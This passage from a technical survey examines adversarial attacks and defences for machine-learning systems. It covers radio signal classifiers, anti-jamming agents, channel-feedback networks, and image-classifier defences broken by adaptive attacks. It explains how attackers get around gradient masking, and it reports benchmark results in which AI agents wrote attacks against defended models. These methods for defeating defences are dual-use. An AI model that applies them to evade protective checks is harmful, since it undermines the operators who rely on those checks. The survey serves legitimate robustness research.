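At a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of −10 dB, the compact network scored 71.7 per cent under the fast gradient method and about 63 per cent under PGD, as good as its teacher. A transformer with ordinary training scored about 55 and 37 per cent. The method also helped on a second set of simulated signals that included fading and bursts of noise. In channels with no direct path, at a PNR of −20 dB, its accuracy under PGD was 19 points higher than with adversarial training and 39 points higher than with ordinary training.

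Distillation made the loss much less sensitive to the input, cutting the average size of its gradient from 0.066 to 0.015. Gradient masking also produces small gradients, but if it were the explanation, attacks built on another network should do more harm than direct ones. PGD examples from a smaller substitute network did less harm, leaving accuracy at 80.0 per cent. This is decent evidence that the robustness is real, though a stronger white-box attack would test this better.

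The researchers added all their perturbations at the classifier's input, which makes more sense in their scenario than it would for a jammer. An eavesdropper uses the classifier to identify the modulation of an enemy's signal, and the enemy adds the perturbation to that signal. Both leave the same antenna, so the enemy has no timing problem and no separate channel to account for. But the result has limited relevance to jamming, because the robust classifier helps someone intercept a transmission and does not help keep a link open.

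### Identifying the kind of jamming

Some radios classify jamming to choose a countermeasure. In *Jamming Identification with Differential Transformer for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to distinguish eight kinds of jamming that drones might meet. They converted each received signal into a 40-by-40-pixel colour image of its power at different times and frequencies, then defended the image almost exactly as one would defend a photograph.

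Their best defence divides the picture into 100 patches and passes it through several parallel branches, each of which ignores a different random set of patches. If an attack depends on a few patches, some branches don't see them, and the network adds up the predictions of all the branches. A second defence trains an ordinary branch to agree with a masked one and then discards the masked branch, so it needs no extra computation in use. The table compares them with two older defences, with budgets in steps of image brightness:

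| Defence | No attack | 3/255 | 8/255 | 14/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 80.4% | 66.8% | 44.7% | 25.1% |
| Feature denoising | 79.7% | 65.4% | 44.6% | 30.1% |
| Consistency training | 80.6% | 69.1% | 52.6% | 40.0% |
| Random masking | 79.9% | 73.6% | 62.3% | 52.4% |

Random masking more than doubled the accuracy of defensive distillation under the largest attack, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean signals. But the attack budget comes from photography and has no clear meaning for a radio. A jammer can change the picture only by transmitting a signal, which the receiver then turns into a picture. Each pixel represents a single power level with three colour values, so an attack that changes those values separately can produce colours that no signal would. The attack may therefore be stronger than anything a jammer could send, while a real jammer with plenty of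 power could alter the picture by far more than 14/255.

### An attack that travels through the air

A fairer test would limit the attacker's transmit energy and send the attack through a radio channel. *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in simulation for a base station with 32 antennas. To aim its signal at a phone, the station needs an estimate of the channel between them. It sends pilots, which are signals whose values the phone already has. The phone uses them to estimate the channel, a neural network compresses the estimate to 208 bits, and a network at the station reconstructs it.

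The attacker transmits during the pilots. Error correction on the return link does not protect against this, because the 208 bits arrive intact but describe the wrong channel. The figures below are for an attacker with a direct path to the phone and 40 per cent of the pilots' transmit energy. The error is the squared error in the reconstructed channel, relative to the channel's size.

| Interference during the pilots | Relative error | Data rate (bits/s/Hz) |
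|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 3.29 |
| Random noise | 0.09 | 3.28 |
| Designed attack | 1.21 | 2.43 |

As with images, the design of the interference did far more harm than its energy alone. The error also depended on the channel. It was 0.14 when the attacker had no direct path and knew only the channel's statistics, but 1.34 when the attacker knew the channel exactly.

Zhai and colleagues defended the feedback networks with adversarial training, alternating between training an attacker network and training the feedback networks. They then trained a new attacker against the finished defence. Across six combinations of channel and power, the defence cut the error by 2.40 to 3.79 dB, or about 42 to 58 per cent. This is the best evidence here that an image defence can work for a radio, because the attack stays within a transmit limit and is adapted to the defence. The success is still modest,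 since a cut of that size would bring an error of 1.21 down to between 0.5 and 0.7, at least six times the error without an attack.

### An anti-jamming agent with faulty sensors

The networks above classify or reconstruct signals, whereas an anti-jamming agent has to choose actions. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts two defences from deep reinforcement learning for such an agent. In the paper's simulation, one transmitter and receiver share five channels with three jammers. Two jammers sweep across the channels in fixed patterns, and the third attacks in the next time slot whenever it detects a transmission above a certain power.

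The agent measures the jamming power on the channels, but its reading for each jammer may be wrong by up to 10 watts. The strongest jammer transmits at about 200 watts and the other two at about 32 watts. This is a state-adversarial decision process, in which a false reading can change the agent's action but not the actual jamming. The agent is a double deep Q-network, which uses two networks to avoid overestimating Q-values.

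The first method uses nearly the same penalty as the SA-DQN agents that play Atari games. During training, when the true measurements are available, it runs 20 steps of PGD to search for the false reading most likely to change the agent's choice. The penalty is lowest when, given that false reading, the best action for the true measurement still scores at least 100 higher than every other action.

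The second method tries to keep the actions in order for every permitted reading. It uses interval bounds to compute the lowest and highest Q-value that each action could have, then squeezes each range towards its centre c:

new value = c + (Q − c) × exp(−ψ × |Q − c|), with ψ = 0.005

Suppose the best action's Q-value could lie between 500 and 600, and another's between 400 and 520. The ranges overlap, so a false reading could make the agent switch actions. The first range is centred at 550 and extends 50 on either side. Squeezing reduces the 50 to 50 × exp(−0.25), or about 39, so the range becomes 511 to 589. The second range shrinks to 416 to 504, and the two no longer overlap. Squeezing cannot separate every pair of ranges, so the training loss also penalises any overlap that remains.

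Compared with an agent trained on perfect measurements, the PGD method lost only 3.11 per cent of throughput and the compression method only 2.38 per cent. When errors reached the full 10 watts, both methods had higher median throughput than the ordinary agent, and their throughput varied less from run to run.

Zhao and colleagues also counted how often each agent chose the action that the ordinary agent would choose with perfect sensing. The ordinary agent itself did so only 42.2 per cent of the time with errors of up to 20 watts, twice the limit used in training. The compression method stayed at around 83.3 per cent as long as errors were within 10 watts. The PGD method reached only 66.7 per cent even with no error, but it lost only about 3 per cent of throughput, so the other actions it chose must often have been nearly as good.

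No method could reach 100 per cent on this measure if similar readings require different actions. For example, the agent might need to stay on a channel with 5 watts of jamming but leave one with 20 watts. A reading of 12 watts is within 10 watts of both. The agent can learn to take the same action in both cases, but that action will be wrong in one of them.

The study gives only limited support for transfer, because its errors come from imperfect sensors. The agent was trained on worst-case errors but tested on random ones, with no adversary trying to steer it into a bad choice. None of the three jammers learns. The paper's largest gain, 93.12 per cent in throughput, comes from letting the agent change power and modulation every millisecond while keeping the same channel for three milliseconds, rather than from robust training. That comparison used perfect measurements.

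### A correct observation and a lost message

The formula for throughput in the same study shows what defences of this kind leave out. For one slot, with an ideal modulation, it is

throughput = μ × B × log₂[1 + S / (J + N)]

S is the received signal power, J is the jamming power on the chosen channel, and N is the noise. B is the bandwidth, 10 MHz. The factor μ is 1 if the resulting rate exceeds 1 megabit per second and 0 otherwise.

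Consider a radio with two channels, where S = 1, N = 0.01 and a jammer delivers J = 100 to whichever channel it attacks:

1. Just before the slot, channel 1 is free and the jammer is on channel 2. The sensor measures both correctly.
2. The agent chooses channel 1. It even has a certificate that no error within its limit would change this choice.
3. The jammer, having predicted the choice, moves to channel 1 as the transmission starts.
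4. The ratio S / (J + N) is about 0.01, which gives 0.14 megabits per second. This is below the threshold, so throughput is zero. Without the jammer it would have been about 67 megabits per second.

The observation was accurate, so a defence against false observations had nothing to correct. The certificate guaranteed that the agent would choose channel 1, and it did. If the agent had picked between the channels at random, it would have avoided the jammer half the time, even if the jammer knew its policy exactly.

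The example also suggests that the two aims can conflict. Robust training makes an agent's choice of channel less likely to change when its readings change, and a learning jammer looks for choices that stay the same. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. An agent could pursue both aims by reading its sensors robustly and then choosing at random among the good channels, and the two steps need not interfere much with each other.

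In principle, adversarial training can apply to jamming, because its min-max formula covers opponents that act in the environment as well as those that alter inputs. A jammer acts in the environment, as does the adversary that pushes a simulated robot. The results for radio are less encouraging. When Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar retrained their two transmitters against a learning jammer, the transmitters eventually stopped sending. Rotating through saved policies, which keeps the transmitters unpredictable, finally worked.

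Jamming during the sensing phase looks more like an attack on an input, but the change can be too large for image defences. Suppose a transmitter treats a channel as idle when it measures a power below 2, and background noise measures 1. An adversary who adds a received power of 5 raises the reading to 6. A defence certified for changes of up to 0.5 does not cover this, and one certified for changes of up to 5 would have to treat busy channels as idle. The reading is also correct, because the adversary really is transmitting. The transmitter's mistake is to assume that the channel will still be busy when the data phase starts.

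The evidence suggests that image and agent defences carry over to radio where a network interprets the signal and the attacker's received power is small, but not where the attacker can drown out the message or occupy the channel. Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish carefully designed perturbations from conventional jamming, which adds power without regard to any classifier.

### Which defences fit which attacks

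The table compares the four kinds of defence across four places where an attacker can attack a radio. "Transmitted data" means the message itself, and "training feedback" means the rewards and measurements that a radio keeps learning from.

| Attack surface | Train on the worst case | Check or clean the input | Prove a bound | Keep the attacker from learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensed input | Applies to limited errors. It kept the agent of Zhao and colleagues steady and roughly halved the error in the study by Zhai and colleagues. | Applies in part. A radio can compare a reading with a prediction, but a jamming signal is really there and may look like an ordinary user. | Applies only if the received change stays within the bound. It secures the choice of action, not the success of the transmission. | Applies in part. Random choices hide the next channel, but the attacker can still disturb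 the measurement. |
| Signal classifier | Applies. The attack is a small change to a network's input, as with images. | Applies. Filters remove part of the perturbation, and rejection works where the radio can afford to lose a signal. | Applies, but the radii are small, and converting them to transmit power requires knowledge of the attacker's channel. | Helps a little. An attacker who doesn't know the channel or the model does less harm, but universal perturbations need less knowledge. |
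| Transmitted data | Applies only if the agent trains against an opponent that jams. Training on false observations does not help. | Does not prevent the loss. A check can reveal jamming, but cannot recover a message that the receiver could not decode. | A bound on false observations does not apply. A limit on the chance of a hit does, if the radio knows the jammer's probabilities. | Applies best. A jammer that covers one channel at a time must predict which one the radio will use. |
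| Training feedback | Does not apply directly. The methods above assume that the rewards and labels used in training are correct. | Applies if the radio can tell a jammed channel from a bad one and correct the reward before it learns from it. | Does not apply. The certificates above cover changes made when the model decides, not changes to its training data. | Applies. Irregular retraining makes poisoning harder to time, and deliberate mistakes can spoil the jammer's own training. |

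## Do the defences hold when the attacker adapts?

A defence that stops every known attack may fail against the next one, because the next attacker can study the defence first. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defence is complete, using whatever they know about it. Because a single working attack is enough to defeat a defence, the defender has to show that none exists. A certificate proves this for perturbations up to a set size. All other defences rely on tests, and people disagree about how well results against old attacks predict results against new ones.

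### Defensive distillation

In ordinary distillation, a small network learns to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used two networks of the same size and changed how they turn class scores z into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

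1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for every training image.
3. Train a second network at the same temperature to reproduce those probabilities.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to react less to small changes because it learned from probabilities, which carry more information than labels. For example, a "7" that resembles a "1" might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The success rate of their attack fell from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on handwritten digits and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

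That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified a standard attack and fooled a distilled digit classifier on 96.4 per cent of images. They explained the cause more fully a month later in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Training at T = 100 divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger, and these stay large when the temperature returns to 1. They measured a rise in the average total size of the scores from 5.8 to 482.

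Suppose an ordinary network gives two classes scores of 5 and 0. The second class has a probability of about 0.007, and an attacker can compute the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects that probability. With scores of 500 and 0, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. A computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero, so the attacker cannot tell which pixels to change. Dividing the scores by 100 restores the gradient without changing which class scores highest. This made some of the earlier attacks work again, but not the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why that one still failed.

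Their own attack avoids the problem by working with the scores directly. In its l2 form, it minimises

(l2 size of the change)² + c × max(0, highest score of any other class − score of the target class)

and tries different values of c to find the smallest change that works. It succeeded on every distilled image. Distillation did force the attacker to make larger changes, with an average l2 size of 0.60 instead of 0.33 on CIFAR-10, but these were still small.

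### Why a useless gradient looks like robustness

Distillation had caused gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Suppose a model first rounds its input to the nearest tenth, and its answer is right at 0.5 and wrong at 0.6. At an input of 0.52 the gradient is zero, because a tiny change still rounds to 0.5. PGD therefore never changes the input, and the test records it as robust, even though an attacker who tries 0.56 gets the wrong answer.

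Athalye and colleagues call this effect "obfuscated gradients" when it follows from the defence's design. They identify three forms and a remedy for each:

| Form | Typical cause | How the attacker gets a useful gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Rounding, or another step with no usable slope | Run the step as usual, but compute the gradient as if it were a similar smooth step |
| Stochastic | Random changes to the input or network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
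| Vanishing or exploding | A very long chain of calculations | Rewrite the search in terms of other variables, so that the gradient bypasses the chain |

They applied these remedies to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30 per cent, well below the roughly 50 per cent that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had not learned to resist strong attacks because it had trained on a weak one.

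In the original results, examples built on a different network had already cut accuracy to 67 per cent, further than the white-box attack had. This was a warning sign, because a white-box attacker should do at least as much damage as a black-box one. Other warning signs are a single-step attack that beats a multi-step one, random guessing that finds examples PGD misses, and an attack that still fails when the change can be any size.

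### Testing by the designers

Designers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The researchers re-tested 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one using existing techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

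The k-winners-take-all defence failed against a better-chosen attack. In each layer, the network keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps up and down and its gradient is valid only over a minute distance. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image to find the overall slope. Their attack cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0 per cent to 0.16 per cent.

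Another defence flagged an image if random noise changed its class scores unusually. Standard attacks produce images that the classifier labels with abnormally high or low confidence, so the detector caught 71.4 per cent of them. Tramèr and colleagues chose a clean image of another class and altered the attacked image until its class scores matched the clean image's. Once they also optimised the match under random noise, the classifier mislabelled every attacked image and the detector caught none.

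The table adds an earlier re-test of ten detectors, which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) includes in its summary of the record.

| Re-test | Defences tested | At least partly broken |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation (2016) | 1 | 1 |
| Detectors (2017) | 10 | 10 |
| ICLR 2018 | 9 | 7 |
| Conference papers (2020) | 13 | 13 |

In total, attacks defeated 31 of the 33 defences, and the two that held both use adversarial training. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The other had claimed only about 15 per cent accuracy, at a smaller perturbation budget. The 33 are not a random sample, and the 2018 study excluded defences with proofs of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues also say that some of the ideas they defeated might still help in another form. But they found that most of the 13 defences they tested added no robustness at all, so a designer's own tests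 were poor evidence even when the designer had tried to adapt the attacks to the defence.

### A fixed set of attacks

AutoAttack, the test suite behind the RobustBench leaderboard, gives designers much less freedom to choose a weak test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses a loss that stays the same if a network multiplies all its scores by 100, so scaling up the scores, as distillation does, would not hide the gradient. The third attack looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches and needs no gradient. A model gets credit for an image only if its answer stays correct under all four attacks.

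*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's designers re-tested more than 50 defended models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench also restricts which models it accepts. A model should generally have non-zero gradients, return the same output each time for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules roughly match the three forms of obfuscated gradients. They exclude many randomised defences and purifiers, whose robustness AutoAttack might overestimate.

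Some models still score too well. In April 2026, four CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench had lost more than a point to a stronger attack:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Network it modifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, large version | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, smaller version | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

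MeanSparse takes a network that has already had adversarial training and flattens small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, the large version seemed to beat the leaderboard's top model, which it is built on. It scored slightly below that model under an attack that treated the flattening as smooth. The attack on Stable Neural ODE created adversarial examples using the unmodified network, then used them against the modified one. All three additions had seemed to improve a robust network, but each ended up scoring lower than the network it was added to.

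Only four of the 99 entries fell this far, which supports the view that a good fixed test predicts later results for most of the models that RobustBench accepts. But many entries are variants of adversarial training, and nobody has designed attacks tailored to most of them.

A more recent defence held up much better against a standard attack than against one designed for it. The defence gives a CIFAR-10 classifier 20 outputs, one for each of the ten real classes and a "dummy" partner for each. Training pushes attacked images of cats into "dummy cat", which the system reports as "cat". Suppose an attack lowers the cat score to 3, while dummy cat rises to 6 and dog to 4. The standard attack has met its goal because "cat" no longer has the highest score, but the system still reports "cat". *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that lowers the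 scores of the real class and its dummy together. Robust accuracy fell from 58.61 per cent under AutoAttack to 29.52 per cent under DAWA.

### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do that analysis. The best combination of agents broke 87 per cent of defences written as teaching exercises and 37 per cent of real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79 per cent of the exercises and 30 per cent of the real defences, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75 and 13 per cent.

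A preprint of the same study by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gives the details. The benchmark has 24 exercises and 51 real implementations. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and breaks a defence if its altered images cut accuracy to below half of the clean figure. The researchers split the work into four stages and counted how many of the 51 real defences Claude Sonnet 3.7 got through at each:

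| Stage | Real defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a single-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a multi-step attack work | 11 |

The agent never got as far as attacking twenty of the defences, so much of the apparent resistance came from untidy research code. No model in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library. When an agent had a working gradient that pointed in the wrong direction, it never managed to correct it, and Tramèr and colleagues thought this skill was the hardest to automate.

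These figures are old for this field. In March 2026 the project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no model newer than Sonnet 3.7, and there seem to be no published results for 2026 models. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on AutoAdvExBench, call Claude Mythos Preview a step-change over earlier models in developing software exploits. This evidence is indirect, because attacking an image classifier is a different task, but current models could probably break well over 37 per cent of the real defences.

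### Planted canaries

Even a strong attack measures average performance on a fixed set of images, which may hide the weakest cases. In November 2026, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, proposed planting weak cases on purpose, an idea they took from privacy research. The auditor picks training images that an attack could easily push into another class, using the estimate

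smallest margin under attack ≈ margin − ε × (sum of the sizes of the margin's gradients)

If the correct class leads the runner-up by 2, the gradients add up to 50 and ε = 8/255, the estimate is 2 − 50 × 8/255 ≈ 0.43. The auditor takes the images with the lowest estimates, called "canaries", changes their labels to the runner-up class and trains the defended model as usual. If the model has learned a canary's false label, the auditor checks whether a change within the budget brings back the true label.

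Jung and Szyller replaced 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images with canaries:

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success | Canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 64.29% |

MART is a form of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified images. The three defences score similarly on the usual measures but differ widely on canaries. With PGD training, half the usual budget was enough to restore 61.13 per cent of the canaries.

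The last two columns, however, measure different things. An ordinary attack pushes an image away from its true class, whereas the audit pushes a mislabelled image back towards its true class, helped by what the network has learned from similar, correctly labelled images. A high audit figure shows that the network's answer is fragile around the planted images, but it is weaker evidence of fragility around ordinary ones.

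Jung and Szyller audited the certificates and found no successful attack within a certified radius. With randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries, so the method gave only weak guarantees where the model was fragile.

### New attackers for agents and radios

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs only rewards, so obfuscated gradients don't stop it. The equivalent of an adaptive attack is to finish the defence, freeze it and train a new attacker against it. Studies of agents and radios vary in whether they do this:

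| Defence | New attacker against the finished defence? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robots trained with a pushing adversary (Pinto and colleagues) | Yes, with the same kinds of push | Better than ordinary training |
| SA-PPO | Only in a later study | Ant's reward under attack fell from 3,412 to 2,511 |
| RADIAL | Only in later studies | Hopper earned 3,487 without an attack and 859 under the strongest |
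| WocaR | Yes, and a later study used many more | It led the first comparison and came last in the second |
| Advis | Yes, 2,328 for each agent | Highest reward under the strongest attacker |
| Runners retrained against one adversary (Gleave and colleagues) | Yes | The new adversaries won at least as often |
| Three filters for a highway agent (Mohan and colleagues) | No, the attack ignored the filters | Unknown |
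| Channel feedback networks (Zhai and colleagues) | Yes | Error fell by 42 to 58 per cent |
| Anti-jamming agent with faulty sensors (Zhao and colleagues) | No, the tests used random errors | Unknown |
| Random and switching channel choices (Wang and colleagues) | In part. The jammer retrained, but kept its algorithm and goal | 39 to 90 per cent accuracy |
| Deliberate wrong decisions (Erpek and colleagues) | In part. The jammer retrained, but did not change its method | 0.216 packets per slot |

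One new attacker may not be enough either, judging by WocaR's later results and by the Go programs, which lost to new attackers even after nine rounds of retraining.

Coding agents make this kind of contest more like the image case, because they can read the defence and rewrite the attack. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, a simulated car's defending agent learned to recover by commanding the controls directly, and a humanoid's agent changed how it checked incoming data. Each change restored the task only temporarily.

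### How much a transmitter can guarantee

For channel access, we can calculate how well a transmitter would do against an ideal jammer. The calculation below is our own, not from the studies above.

Suppose k channels are good, and the transmitter and jammer both know which ones. In each slot, the transmitter uses one channel and the jammer blocks one, and neither knows the other's choice in advance.

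1. If the transmitter picks evenly at random among the good channels, the jammer hits it with a probability of at most 1/k, whatever the jammer has learned. The transmitter succeeds in at least (k − 1)/k of slots on average.
2. If the jammer picks evenly at random among the good channels, it hits any good channel the transmitter uses with a probability of 1/k. Using a bad channel fails anyway. So no transmitter can succeed in more than (k − 1)/k of slots on average.

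The two limits are equal, so (k − 1)/k is the most that any transmitter can guarantee:

| Good channels | Success a transmitter can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 8 | 87.5% |
| 16 | 93.75% |

A transmitter does worse when it chooses between channels unevenly. If it uses one of two good channels 60 per cent of the time, an ideal jammer always blocks that channel, and the transmitter succeeds only 40 per cent of the time.

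In the 16-channel experiment of Wang and colleagues, two channels are good at a time, so the limit against an ideal jammer is 50 per cent. Their best defence reached about 90 per cent, so the jammer they tested was weaker than ideal. It observed only one channel per slot and had to infer from it both the rotation of good channels and the transmitter's pattern of choices. A cheap jammer with a narrow receiver may well be limited in the same way, and the 90 per cent could hold against it. Wang and colleagues did not test a jammer that monitored all 16 channels, which could observe the transmitter's choice in every slot.

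Their PID-controlled defence, which reached 39 per cent, compares less well. Choosing evenly between the two good channels would guarantee more and needs no model of the jammer. It also does not reduce performance when nobody is jamming, provided the two channels are equally good. But the transmitter must be able to identify both, and the published accuracy figures show only how often the channel it chose was good.

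The drone agent's 96 to 97 per cent is also above the limit for 16 good channels, so its jammer could have done more damage by choosing channels at random.

If the jammer can block j of the k good channels at once, the same argument gives a limit of (k − j)/k. When j equals k, the limit is zero, so no way of choosing channels helps.
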